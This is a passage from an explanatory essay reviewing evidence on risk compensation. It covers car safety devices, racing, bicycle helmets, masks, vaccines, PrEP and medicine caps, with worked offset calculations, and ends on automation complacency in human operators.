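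Wilde, who used the trial to support risk homeostasis, reported that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, which implies an offset of about 100%. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* identifies six ways in which the drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions. This overestimation is closer to Viscusi's lulling effect than to Peltzman's theory.

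A taxi driver also has more to gain from driving fast than most people, since a quicker trip leaves time for another fare. Researchers in Oslo filmed 213 taxis on their way to the airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) reports that drivers with anti-lock brakes left significantly less time between themselves and the car in front. They did not drive faster, but heavy traffic may have prevented it. They also wore seat belts less often, though other differences between the drivers or their cars could explain that.

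The Oslo researchers had predicted that drivers would compensate more for brakes, which help prevent a crash, than for airbags, which only reduce injuries. The shorter following distances supported this. But the drivers had not received their brakes at random, and the study did not measure how many extra crashes the shorter distances caused.

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, found no such change in its own test. It lent drivers six instrumented cars for two months at a time, one month with anti-lock brakes and one month without. The type of brake had no significant effect on any measure of driving that the researchers examined. But a month may be too short for new habits to form, and people who know their car is recording them may drive more carefully than usual.

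Anti-lock brakes can also prevent fewer accidents than engineers expect even when drivers take no more risk. On wet roads in five American states, cars with the brakes were about 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but about 30% more likely to be struck from behind, perhaps because they stopped sooner than the driver behind expected. In Britain, the transport research laboratory TRL found that women and older men whose cars had anti-lock brakes had more accidents than those whose cars did not. This was true even of those who knew about the brakes, possibly because younger men are physically better able to use them.

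Other road users can benefit too. Matthes (2010) found in German accident data that anti-lock brakes and stability control reduce the damage when another driver causes the accident. Peltzman's finding that harm moved from drivers to people outside the car therefore does not apply to every safety device.

### Airbags and the people who buy them

Vertlib and colleagues describe two studies with conflicting conclusions about whether drivers compensate for airbags. A 1995 study found that drivers of cars with airbags drove more aggressively and put other people at greater risk. A 2003 study attributed this to the kind of people who had chosen airbags and found no evidence that the airbags had changed anyone's driving. If people who expect to crash are more likely to buy a car with an airbag, those cars will have more crashes even if their owners drive as they always have.

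In 2006, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering published one of the best-known findings of a large offset, based on five years of accident data from Washington State. According to Motor Authority's *Airbag and ABS safety in the spotlight again*, they concluded that airbags and anti-lock brakes did not reduce accidents or injuries. Maheshri and Winston now describe the result a little more carefully, saying that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early versions of both devices. Either description implies an offset of roughly 100%.

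This is hard to reconcile with the many studies, cited by O'Neill and Williams in their reply to Wilde, that found fewer driver deaths in cars with airbags. Maheshri and Winston stress that attitudes to risk influence both which cars people choose and how they drive, and that researchers usually can't observe those attitudes. This problem may at least partly affect their own 2006 result.

### Stock-car racing

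The clearest evidence that safer equipment can cause more crashes comes from NASCAR, which organises the main stock-car races in the United States. The economist Russell Sobel and his former student Todd Nesbit examined 21 years of its accident reports and found that safety rules had led to more accidents (*Scientists study NASCAR safety rules*, 2007). Laws, weather and road conditions vary widely across public roads, but in racing Sobel and Nesbit could compare the same drivers on the same tracks and in the same weather as their cars became safer.

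Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a rule requiring drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint, which keeps the head from snapping forward in a crash. In a passage quoted by Econlib, they write that the rule "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" but increased the number of accidents per race. They also found a greater risk to spectators and pit crews.

The restraint can protect drivers very well even if they respond strongly to it. In an invented example, a race has eight crashes, and one crash in ten seriously injures a driver, which gives 0.8 serious injuries per race. The restraint lowers the chance of injury to one in a hundred, so engineers expect 0.08 injuries, a cut of 90%. But drivers race more aggressively, and the number of crashes rises to ten. Injuries therefore fall to 0.1, a cut of 87.5%, so the extra crashes offset only about 3% of the expected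 reduction. The restraint doesn't make crashes less dangerous for spectators and pit crews, however, and if their danger is proportional to the number of crashes, it rises by 25%.

Racing drivers have much stronger reasons to compensate than ordinary motorists. When a rule makes everyone safer, a driver who stays as cautious as before may lose to those who don't, whereas a commuter who drives 10% faster on a 20-minute trip saves less than two minutes. Racing drivers also know exactly what equipment they have, and they have no speed limits, traffic lights or child passengers to consider. Racing easily meets all four of Hedlund's conditions, so it is one of the places where risk compensation should be strongest, and the increase in crashes in racing is probably a poor guide to the size of the effect on public roads.

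### Stability control and a problem of counting

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Most drivers rarely set it off. In *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024) combined earlier studies and found that it reduced the types of crash it should help most with (single-car crashes, running off the road and rollovers) by an average of 38% to 75%. The effect on all crashes is much smaller, because most don't begin with a skid. In one large Canadian study, stability control cut the relevant crashes by about 41% but all crashes by only about 10%.

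Individual results vary widely. In one set of American studies of passenger cars, the reduction in crashes in which the car left the road ranged from 28% in Florida to 66% in California, where the figures covered only Mercedes cars. af Wåhlberg and Dorn also warn that the usual method may exaggerate the benefit and that drivers may adapt to the system over many years.

Researchers rarely know how far each car has travelled or in what conditions, so they use one type of crash to estimate exposure to another. Suppose a group of cars without stability control has 100 skidding crashes and 100 crashes of a type that it shouldn't affect. A similar group with stability control has 50 skidding crashes and 100 of the other type. The researchers divide one ratio by the other:

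(50/100) ÷ (100/100) = 0.5

Researchers compare skidding crashes with other crashes and conclude that stability control halves skidding crashes. Suppose a group of drivers would have 100 crashes of each type without stability control, and 50 skidding crashes and 100 others with it if they drove the same way. If they instead drive faster and have 20% more crashes of both types, they have 60 skidding crashes and 120 others, so the ratio of skidding crashes to others is still 0.5. The true cut in skidding crashes is 40%, but the method shows a 50% cut and no offset from faster driving.

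Researchers can reduce this error by using a comparison crash that the driver's own risk-taking barely affects, such as being hit from behind. The comparison figure then stays at 100, and the calculation gives the correct cut of 40%. But af Wåhlberg and Dorn found that some studies included the cars that hit the one in front, and many did not make clear which cars they had counted. The large average benefit of stability control makes it very unlikely that riskier driving offsets the whole effect, but these studies can't rule out a partial offset.

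### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the car detects that it is about to hit something. The best American data come from PARTS, a partnership between car makers and NHTSA that the research organisation MITRE runs. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (MITRE, 2025) estimated that emergency braking prevented 49% of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. The figure was about 52% for drivers under 25 and 35% for those aged 75 or over. This is weak evidence against risk compensation, since young drivers might have been expected to benefit least if they drove more recklessly because they had the system, but age groups also differ in many other ways.

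In August 2026, the partnership looked for the conditions in which emergency braking works less well. MITRE's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. If emergency braking works, cars that have it should be less likely to hit others from behind. On dry roads, 20.6% of the cars that hit another from behind had emergency braking, compared with 38.2% of a comparison group of cars that had been hit from behind. On ice or frost, the gap was much smaller, with figures of 30.5% and 36.0%. The researchers also found more equipped cars than expected in crashes on curved roads and in crashes involving older drivers.

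This pattern could arise because drivers trust the system too much on icy roads, because tyres have too little grip for any braking system to stop the car in time, or because sensors work badly in winter. MITRE mentions the last two as possible explanations. Its researchers did not measure how people drove and could not tell whether the system was on when the car crashed. The study was meant to find conditions that need further investigation, so it gives no basis for calculating an offset.

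The 49% figure may already reflect some changes in behaviour. The comparison group consists of cars hit from behind, so if drivers with emergency braking follow too closely and hit more cars, the estimated benefit falls. But if the system makes cars stop so suddenly that others run into them more often, as may have happened with anti-lock brakes on wet roads, the method exaggerates the benefit.

### Speeding tickets in Israel

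Drivers can trade safety for time directly by speeding, and Israel has unusually complete records of speeding. Vertlib and colleagues matched the tickets police issued in 2018 to records of 2.6 million cars, divided into 6,318 models. They studied three systems that use sounds and lights to warn drivers when they drift out of their lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian or cyclist. None brakes or steers for the driver.

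Car models with these warning systems had roughly 11% to 14% more speeding tickets, after allowing for the number of cars, average distance driven and type of car. The researchers then added parking tickets to the analysis as a measure of drivers' willingness to break rules. The overall link between warning systems and speeding disappeared, but it remained for models with many parking tickets. Vertlib and colleagues conclude that safety systems may make people who already tend to break traffic rules drive more riskily, while having no detectable effect on everyone else.

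The data don't firmly establish this. They record tickets by car model rather than by driver and cover only one year, so they can't show whether the same person began speeding after getting a safer car. Warning systems may be more common in newer and more powerful cars, whose owners tend to drive faster. Parking tickets are also an imperfect measure of character. A model with 30,000 cars on the road will get more parking and speeding tickets than one with 20, even if its drivers are no worse, and the researchers' adjustment for the number of cars may not have fully removed this effect.

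Even if the systems did cause the extra tickets, the study does not show whether faster driving cancelled a small or large part of their benefit, because it did not measure crashes. Tickets are also a rough guide to speeding, since police miss most of it and there was only about one speeding ticket for every 20 cars.

### Driver assistance in Texas

Two of the researchers who thought drivers had cancelled out the benefits of early airbags later reached a much more favourable conclusion about newer driver aids. Maheshri, Winston and Wu studied every vehicle registered in Texas between 2010 and 2018, including those that never crashed. They focused on packages of features that usually included automatic braking, lane warnings and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead.

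Car makers often introduced these packages in expensive versions of a model before cheaper ones. The top version of the Acura MDX, for example, got one in 2015 and the middle version in 2018, while the basic version had none during the study. The researchers could therefore compare very similar cars with and without driver assistance. They also checked whether safer drivers had switched to the more expensive versions when the packages arrived, and found little sign of it.

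Maheshri and colleagues found that driver assistance cut single-vehicle accidents by 14%, multi-vehicle accidents by 11%, and fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third. The estimate for fatal multi-vehicle accidents was too uncertain to be useful, with a plausible range from a 22% cut to a 28% increase. They found no significant change in how far people drove.

These figures come from accidents on real roads, so they already include the effect of any extra risks that drivers took. Drivers might have texted more and watched the road less, but not enough to cancel the whole benefit. In an earlier draft, Maheshri and colleagues estimated that the aids cut all accidents by more than 50%. The size of the benefit therefore seems to depend heavily on the method, but both versions concluded that the aids made driving safer.

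MITRE's 49% and the 11% in Texas measure different things, so the difference between them does not show how much drivers' behavior offset the benefit. Suppose a car has 100 accidents with other vehicles per million miles, and in 25 of them it runs into the car ahead. Emergency braking that prevents 49% of those 25 would cut the total by about 12%. Texas could therefore have seen an 11% cut with almost no change in how people drove.

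### Emergency features and everyday ones

Drivers may compensate less for a feature that acts only in an emergency than for one they use every day. *Safety Impacts of Active Safety and Driving Automation Features* (2025) separates features that occasionally act to prevent a crash from those that take over some or all of the driving. Someone whose car has never braked by itself has little reason to think about emergency braking. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control every day has many chances to learn that the car will slow down by itself, and may stop watching the road closely.

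The large benefits of stability control and emergency braking fit this idea, as do the extra speeding tickets in cars with frequent warnings. But anti-lock brakes also act only when a driver brakes hard, and the Munich taxi drivers still seem to have relied on them. Drivers who know their brakes will work on a wet road can take that into account at every junction, even if the system rarely switches on. Drivers' expectations of a feature may therefore matter more than how often it operates.

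This is difficult to test because car makers sell features together. Every car with emergency braking in the PARTS study also had a collision warning, and the packages in Texas combined emergency features with everyday ones. Researchers could fit the same emergency braking system to a group of cars and explain it to a random half of the drivers. If those drivers then followed the car ahead more closely than the other half did, knowing about the system would be the likely reason.

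### What each study implies about the offset

Most of these studies don't report both the expected and the actual safety gain for the same kind of harm, so an offset can't be calculated from them.

| Measure | Study design | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|
| US car standards of the 1960s | Peltzman compared actual deaths with a forecast | About 100%, but the forecast was unreliable |
| US car standards of the 1960s | Garbacz re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data | Little or none |
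| Seat-belt laws | Cohen and Einav compared belt use and deaths across US states | No significant evidence of one |
| Anti-lock brakes | Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars | About 100%, going by Wilde's account of the accidents |
| Anti-lock brakes | Researchers filmed 213 Oslo taxis | Not computable: following distances were shorter, but there is no crash estimate |
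| Anti-lock brakes | NHTSA compared a month with the brakes and a month without | Not computable: no change in driving, and no crash estimate |
| Early airbags and anti-lock brakes | Winston, Maheshri and Mannering analysed Washington State accidents | Roughly 100%, with no exact figure |
| Head-and-neck restraints in racing | Pope and Tollison compared NASCAR races before and after the rule | Not computable: crashes rose, but serious driver injuries almost disappeared |
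| Stability control | af Wåhlberg and Dorn combined earlier crash studies | Not computable: the studies don't separate out behaviour |
| Lane, distance and pedestrian warnings | Vertlib and colleagues compared speeding tickets across car models | Not computable: tickets rose, but there is no crash estimate |
| Automatic emergency braking | MITRE compared cars that hit others with cars hit from behind | Not computable: no measure of driving behaviour |
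| Driver-assistance packages | Maheshri and colleagues compared versions of the same models in Texas | Not computable, but below 100%: accidents fell by 11–14% after any change in behaviour |

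## Helmets, masks, vaccines and medicine caps

There are many experiments on risk compensation in cycling and health, but most record how people behave. Very few count injuries or infections, which are needed to calculate how much of a safety measure's benefit is offset by riskier behavior. These fields should be able to provide cleaner evidence than driving does, because researchers can randomly assign helmets and masks far more easily than cars with better brakes.

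### A helmet in the laboratory

*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports one of the best-known experiments on bicycle helmets. The researchers told 80 adults that a device on their heads would track their eye movements while they used a computer. They randomly assigned 39 people to wear the device on a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear it on a baseball cap. The eye-tracking was a sham, and nobody described the helmet as safety equipment.

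The participants then played a gambling game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon on the screen and added pretend money to a pot. Players could bank the money at any time, but they lost the pot if the balloon burst, which happened at a random point between 1 and 128 presses. Over 30 balloons, the helmet group averaged 40.4 presses on the balloons that didn't burst, compared with 31.1 for the cap group. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about their taste for thrills and new experiences (23.2 out of 40, compared with 18.8).

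Hedlund argued that people will not compensate for a measure they don't notice. Gamble and Walker suggest that a helmet can bring safety to mind without the wearer being aware of it, and so encourage risks that the helmet doesn't reduce. If that happened on the road, a cyclist wearing a helmet might take more risks of injuring his knees and elbows as well as his head.

The game is a strange guide to recklessness, however, because pressing more was the better way to play. A balloon survives n presses with a probability of about 1 − n/128, so a player who always stops at n wins on average

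n × (1 − n/128)

Average winnings per balloon are highest when a player stops at 64 presses. Stopping at 40 wins about 28 units on average, and stopping at 31 wins about 24. Both groups stopped too early to maximize their winnings, but the people in helmets came closer.

In *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, Radun and Lajunen object that the experimenters knew the purpose of the study and which headgear each participant wore. The experimenters spent some time fitting the equipment and could have unintentionally conveyed what they expected. Some participants may also have been students who had heard of the laboratory's earlier helmet research. Radun and Lajunen find it odd that the helmet appeared to have a larger effect on the thrill-seeking questionnaire, which measures a personality trait, than on the game. One possible reason is that chance put more thrill-seekers in the helmet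 group, but this can't be checked because participants filled in the questionnaire only after putting on the headgear.

Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate the result with 40 people and a different game. Players chose between a gamble that paid 11 cents or nothing and a safer one with the same average payout, such as 5 or 6 cents. The helmet group did not take more risks overall, and the two groups had almost the same thrill-seeking scores (22.5 and 22.1). But the helmet wearers chose the riskier gamble about half the time however safe the alternative was, and their brain activity suggested they were exerting less control over their choices. With only 20 people in each group, the study had a somewhat less than even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the balloon game, so its failure to confirm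 the original finding does not refute it.

### Helmets on the road

Evidence from actual cycling is less favourable to risk compensation. A 2019 systematic review found 23 studies of whether helmet wearers behave more riskily. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. In many of the studies, helmet wearers cycled more safely than non-wearers.

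That count is less decisive than it looks, because cautious people are more likely to buy a helmet. They may ride more carefully than other cyclists even if the helmet has made them a little bolder. Comparing the same riders with and without a helmet avoids this problem. Norwegian researchers who did this on a steep hill found that regular helmet users rode more slowly without one, while people who didn't normally wear a helmet rode no faster with one. Gamble and Walker, who discuss the result, point out that these riders knew they were trying both conditions. If the pattern is real, a law requiring helmets may not make reluctant wearers ride much faster, at least at first.

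In a randomised trial in France, Messiah and colleagues filmed 587 cyclists. Helmets made no difference to women's speed, but men with helmets rode 2.4 km/h faster. The researchers considered this too small to cancel the helmet's protection.

A rough calculation supports them. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* cites a combined analysis of 16 studies in which helmets lowered the odds of a head injury in a crash by 60%. If 30 in 100 bareheaded cyclists who crash injure their heads, about 15 in 100 would do so with helmets. Helmeted riders would therefore have to crash about twice as often to suffer as many head injuries. For a man who would otherwise ride at 17 km/h, an extra 2.4 km/h is an increase of 14%. It would make his crashes more frequent and more severe, but it seems unlikely to double his head injuries. This reasoning doesn't extend to the rest of the body.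 A helmet doesn't protect the collarbone, and in the same analysis the odds of a neck injury were 36% higher with a helmet, although the data were also consistent with no difference.

### Drivers who pass too close

A helmet might also change how other people behave. In a study published in 2007, Walker rode around Salisbury and Bristol, sometimes with a helmet and sometimes without, while hidden sensors on his bicycle recorded how much room 2,355 vehicles gave him. On average, drivers came closer when he wore the helmet. He thought they might see a helmeted cyclist as less at risk. Closer passing would offset some of the helmet's benefit even if the cyclist rode no differently.

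Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, re-analysed Walker's data. Drivers had passed him an average of 8.5 cm closer when he wore a helmet, but the difference shrank to 5.8 cm after Olivier and Walter adjusted for city, vehicle size and his distance from the kerb. About 5.2% of drivers passed within one metre, a common safety limit, when he wore a helmet and 4.1% when he did not, which was not a statistically significant difference. The two concluded that helmets were not associated with close passing.

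Walker and a co-author replied in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* (2019) that Olivier and Walter's analysis answered a different question. Sorting every pass into "close" or "not close" discards most of the information, and they argued that it left too few close passes to detect a difference. They have a point, because only about 110 of the 2,355 passes were under a metre, and Olivier and Walter's estimate was consistent with anything from 24% lower odds of a close pass with a helmet to 68% higher. When they moved the limit to 1.5 or 2 metres, the difference became significant.

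Both sides therefore agree that drivers in this experiment left slightly less room when Walker wore a helmet, but they disagree about whether it matters. Olivier and Walter stress that the difference appeared mainly among drivers who had left plenty of space. Walker's reply treats near-misses and collisions as points on the same scale, so if all drivers passed slightly closer, more of them could hit the cyclist. Neither side had the collision data to resolve this. Walker's position on the road affected passing distance far more than what he wore. Drivers left 28 cm more room when he rode 25 cm from the kerb than when he rode 1.25 metres out.

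Radun and Lajunen's more basic objection is that Walker knew when he was wearing the helmet and what he expected to find. If he turned his head more often without it, drivers would have left him more room because he seemed about to change direction. To rule this out, someone else would have to repeat the experiment with riders who don't know its purpose.

### Masks and time away from home

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that medical masks could give people a false sense of security and lead them to neglect other measures such as hand washing. American states and counties introduced mask mandates on different dates, which gave researchers a natural experiment. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data to compare the two weeks before each mandate with the two weeks after.

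People spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after a mask order, a fall of roughly 2% to 4%, and made more visits to some businesses, especially restaurants. Yan and colleagues allowed for the weather, case numbers, business reopenings and growing weariness with staying at home. But not all pairs of neighbouring states with and without an order showed the same pattern. The data are also county averages, so they can't show whether the people who went out more were the ones who had put on masks.

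Yan and colleagues could not tell whether infections rose or fell as a result. Suppose someone used to spend six hours a day away from home and now spends 24 minutes more, an increase of about 7%. If masks cut the risk of each hour out by 20%, the person's total risk still falls by 15%, so the extra time offsets 27% of the masks' benefit. Masks would have to cut the hourly risk by a little over 6% to make up for the extra time, and by more if people spent it in restaurants, where they take their masks off to eat. Some people may have been staying at home more than the danger justified, and for them the order could have been a useful reason to go out.

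Aranguren and colleagues measured a more direct response, how close people stand to someone wearing a mask. In more than 4,500 encounters on the streets of Paris, researchers with or without a mask stood one metre from pedestrians and asked for directions. Pedestrians came 1 to 4 cm closer when the researcher wore a mask. The team then modelled infection risk using assumptions deliberately unfavourable to masks. Even if masks only halved the risk at a given distance and people moved 15 cm closer, masks gave a net benefit at every distance considered. This is fairly strong evidence that the offset is below 100% in a short conversation. The study did not test whether masks affect the decision to have a conversation or go to a party, and Yan and colleagues found a change in decisions of that kind.

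In a virtual-reality version with 64 volunteers, people came 12% to 18% closer to masked characters, a much bigger response than on the street. Laboratory and field results also differ in the wider literature. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 papers in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* and found no consistent pattern. People kept less distance from someone in a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but kept the same distance or more in 5 of 6 field experiments.

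The shorter distance people keep from masked strangers in the laboratory may come from standing further than usual from unmasked strangers, rather than closer than usual to masked ones. One experiment also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not an issue. They kept about that distance from people in masks and stood further from people without them.

### Vaccines and perceived risk

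A vaccinated person who feels safer might stop taking other precautions. *Does COVID-19 vaccination affect risk perception and adherence to preventive behaviors?* (2025) combined six studies with 9,115 participants and found that vaccinated and unvaccinated people thought the disease was almost equally dangerous, with average ratings of 70.3 and 70.8 on a scale of 0 to 100.

This is little evidence for or against risk compensation. If vaccination had not changed people's sense of danger, they would have had no reason to behave differently, and the figures would be equal. But the figures would also be equal under risk homeostasis, because vaccinated people would go out more until they felt as exposed as before. Only data on behaviour can distinguish the two explanations, and the review did not pool its data on behaviour. The individual studies it describes had mixed results. Most vaccinated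 people kept wearing masks, and those who had had a booster took more precautions than others. In one study, however, handwashing fell by 15% and distancing by 22% after vaccination, while use of public transport rose by 18%. Rules and habits were changing at the same time, so vaccination may not have caused these changes.

Kourtidis, Fasolo and Galizzi (2024), in *Encouraging vaccination against COVID-19 has no compensatory spillover effects*, tested vaccine publicity on unvaccinated adults in Britain in the summer of 2021. They randomly assigned each person to receive either no message or one about the medical benefits of vaccination, its benefits to society, or the freedoms that came with a vaccination certificate. The messages had no effect on whether people intended to take other precautions, and further tests ruled out even fairly small effects.

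The experiment assigned messages at random and did not vaccinate anyone. The messages came from an earlier eight-country trial, where they had not consistently made people more willing to be vaccinated. A message that doesn't make people more willing to be vaccinated probably doesn't make them feel safer, so they would have no reason to take more risks. Kourtidis and colleagues also compared 332 vaccinated people with 311 unvaccinated people and found that the vaccinated group intended to take more precautions. As they acknowledge, people chose whether to be vaccinated, and careful people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to take precautions.

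In a Swedish experiment at the end of 2020, before vaccines were generally available, people became less willing to keep their distance after reading that safe and effective ones were coming. This could have been a harmful mistake, or they could have thought the crisis was nearly over. Either way, they were responding to protection they expected but didn't yet have, and a study of vaccinated people would miss that effect.

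### Pills that prevent HIV

People who take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) as prescribed are very unlikely to catch HIV. The pills don't protect against syphilis, gonorrhoea or chlamydia, so users who give up condoms lose protection against those infections. In *Give PrEP a chance*, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) accept that some users have more sex without condoms. About half of the 41 participants interviewed in one British trial said they were taking more risks. But Rojas Castro and colleagues found no evidence that such changes in behaviour had undermined PrEP's protection against HIV, and they think researchers should stop calling these changes risk compensation.

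This dispute is partly about words. Giving up condoms because of the pills is risk compensation in the ordinary sense, but it can offset very little of the pills' benefit. Suppose a group of people would have 100 HIV infections and 100 cases of syphilis a year without the pills. Suppose also that the pills cut the chance of catching HIV at each encounter by 90%, and that infections rise in proportion to the amount of sex without condoms.

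| Sex without condoms | HIV infections | Offset for HIV | Syphilis cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 0% | 100 |
| Doubles | 20 | 11% | 200 |
| Rises fivefold | 50 | 44% | 500 |
| Rises tenfold | 100 | 100% | 1,000 |

Even a moderate change in behaviour would cause a lot more syphilis, though it would take an enormous change to cancel the HIV-prevention pills' benefit for HIV. Nobody expected the pills to reduce syphilis, so there is no expected reduction for the extra cases to offset. A health service has to count those cases directly and compare them with the HIV infections prevented.

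PrEP's real effect on other infections is harder to establish than the table implies. PrEP users are tested regularly, which raises the recorded rate by finding infections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Testing also leads to earlier treatment, which stops people passing infections on. In one model that Rojas Castro and colleagues cite, routine testing could reduce these infections overall if enough gay and bisexual men took PrEP.

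Combined results from randomised trials show little difference in sexually transmitted infections between people on PrEP and those without it, but many of those trials used a placebo. Participants in a placebo trial don't know whether their pill is real, so both groups have the same reason to keep using condoms and should behave alike, even if people who knew they were taking the drug would behave very differently. To measure how feeling protected changes behaviour, researchers would have to convince one group that it was protected and the other that it was not, which Rojas Castro and colleagues say would be unethical.

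### Medicine caps

In 1984, Viscusi used American records of poisonings among children under five as evidence for a lulling effect, in which people relax because they overrate a safety device. Aspirin poisonings kept falling after the government required safety caps in 1972, but he found no clear sign that the caps had sped up the decline. By the late 1970s, around half of aspirin poisonings involved a bottle that someone had left open. Meanwhile, poisonings from other painkillers, which the early rules did not cover, were rising. Viscusi attributed about 3,500 extra poisonings a year to parents who had become careless with medicines in general.

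The rise in poisonings from other painkillers is the most distinctive part of this evidence, but also the easiest to explain in another way. Acetaminophen was replacing aspirin in many homes during those years, so more children had access to it. The estimate of 3,500 therefore depends on how well it accounts for growing sales.

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, reached a much more favourable conclusion about prescription drugs, which came under the rules in 1974. In *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (1996), he compared child deaths up to 1992 with the number he would have expected without the caps, allowing for changes in how many drugs people took and for the general decline in accidental deaths. He estimated that the caps had cut deaths by up to 45% and saved about 460 children.

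Both findings can be true. Viscusi mainly studied poisonings from aspirin and similar painkillers, most of them nonfatal, while Rodgers studied deaths from prescription drugs. A cap that slows a child down may mean he swallows three tablets instead of thirty before a parent arrives, which would prevent a death but still count as a poisoning. Parents may also take more care with heart pills than with aspirin. But both estimates, like Peltzman's work on cars, depend on a forecast of what would have happened without the rules, and a different forecast would change the estimates.

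Rodgers's figure allows a rough guess at the largest plausible offset. To pass the federal test, a package had to keep out at least 80% of young children, even after they had been shown how to open it. If the caps would otherwise have cut deaths by the same 80%, a real cut of 45% would be 44% smaller than expected. Some of that gap arose because patients could ask the pharmacist for an ordinary cap. Some arose because people found the caps a nuisance and left bottles open, which is a change in behaviour but not a result of false confidence. The share due to false confidence is therefore probably well below 44%, and the caps would have saved many lives even if it accounted for the whole gap.

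### What people say and what they do for half an hour

Many of these studies rely on people's own accounts, which are especially poor at revealing a small offset. Millest and colleagues cite a review that found people can overstate how well they follow protective rules by up to five times. If 20% of unmasked shoppers clean their hands at the door and only 15% of masked shoppers do, the rate is a quarter lower among masked shoppers. But a survey won't show that difference if nearly everyone in both groups claims to do it every time. In 12 of the self-report studies that Millest and colleagues found, people reported only what they expected or intended to do.

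Short experiments could exaggerate some reactions to safety measures and miss others. A volunteer in a virtual room has little to think about except the masked figure in front of him, so he may react more strongly than he would on a busy street. He also has no time to learn from experience, whereas a parent finds out over months how often a toddler gets past a safety cap, and a cyclist needs many rides to discover how fast he wants to ride with a helmet on.

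Neither method counts injuries. A better study would give helmets to a random half of several thousand cyclists who don't own one, then follow everyone's hospital records for years. Broken arms would be as informative as head injuries, because helmets can't prevent them. Suppose engineers expect helmets to halve head injuries, but in the trial head injuries fall by 45% and broken arms rise by 10%. That would mean the riders given helmets crashed about 10% more often, which offset a tenth of the expected benefit. The trial would have to be very large, however. If one cyclist in a thousand has a serious head injury each year, 10,000 riders would have only about ten a year, far too few to measure a difference of that kind.

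### Risk compensation as an argument against protection

Some public health researchers think the idea of risk compensation has done more harm than the behaviour it describes. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, argued that people use it to stop effective measures they already dislike. They looked at reviews of helmets, HIV prevention pills, male circumcision to prevent HIV and vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and found no evidence of compensation across a population. For masks, they found six randomised trials that had recorded handwashing, which did not fall in any of the trials and rose in two. They quote Barry Pless, a Canadian specialist in childhood injuries, who called the theory "a dead horse" in 2016, and argue that it should now be abandoned.

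Rojas Castro and colleagues describe similar earlier fears about the contraceptive pill, treatment for syphilis, clean needles for drug users and the HPV vaccine. In 2015, after trials had shown that PrEP worked, critics of its introduction said that governments still lacked information on matters such as "people's own responsibility to use a condom". This is more a moral objection than a prediction about infections. Olivier and Walter say that campaigners against compulsory helmets have likewise cited Walker's overtaking study, although a difference of a few centimetres in passing distance is hardly a good reason to ride without a helmet.

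But the evidence is not strong enough to justify abandoning the theory of risk compensation. None of the six mask trials was designed to detect it, and all of them measured handwashing, when the main worry was that people would stand closer together or go out more. *Risk compensation in times of COVID-19* (2024), written partly in reply to Mantzari and colleagues, reviewed 19 papers on masks and distance and called the evidence inconclusive. It recommended introducing mask rules anyway, along with a campaign to remind people to keep their distance. Pless, an opponent of the theory, also had to apologise in *Correction* (2016) for attributing inaccurate quotations to Gamble and Walker.

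Mantzari and colleagues accept that some people compensate, but say that a policy should be judged by its average effect. That average can hide harm to the people who compensate. Suppose helmets halve the risk of injury in a crash, and 90 cyclists in 100 ride as before while the other ten have three times as many crashes. Injuries across the group fall by 40% instead of 50%, so the extra crashes cancel only 20% of the benefit. But those ten riders are now 50% more likely to be hurt than they were without helmets, and they suffer a quarter of all the injuries.

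The real data contain hints of such groups. Only men rode faster in the French helmet trial, and Millest and colleagues describe a field experiment in which only men stood closer to people in masks. Rojas Castro and colleagues cite an analysis in which a quarter of PrEP users had about three-quarters of the sexually transmitted infections. Researchers who divide their participants in enough ways will, by chance, find some group that seems to compensate, so the results for men need repeating. The concentration of infections is real, but PrEP may not have caused it, since those users may have been at high risk before they started taking the pills.

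Evidence of an offset is a weak reason to withhold a safety measure. If riskier behaviour offsets 20% of a helmet's benefit, the helmet still prevents 80% of the injuries it was expected to prevent. Withholding it on these grounds would require evidence of an offset close to or above 100%, or of serious harm to other people. No study described here shows either for helmets, masks, vaccines, PrEP or medicine caps. When a few people account for most of the compensation, a health service can usually respond directly, for instance by testing PrEP users for other infections every few months.

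## How reliable protection dulls attention

A driver who speeds up because his car has better brakes chooses to do so, but automation complacency can set in without any such decision. People who monitor a system that almost never fails also get no practice doing the work themselves, so when it does fail, they may notice late and respond badly.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong. Companies install the system because it controls the plant better than a person can, yet they ask a person to judge whether it is working properly.

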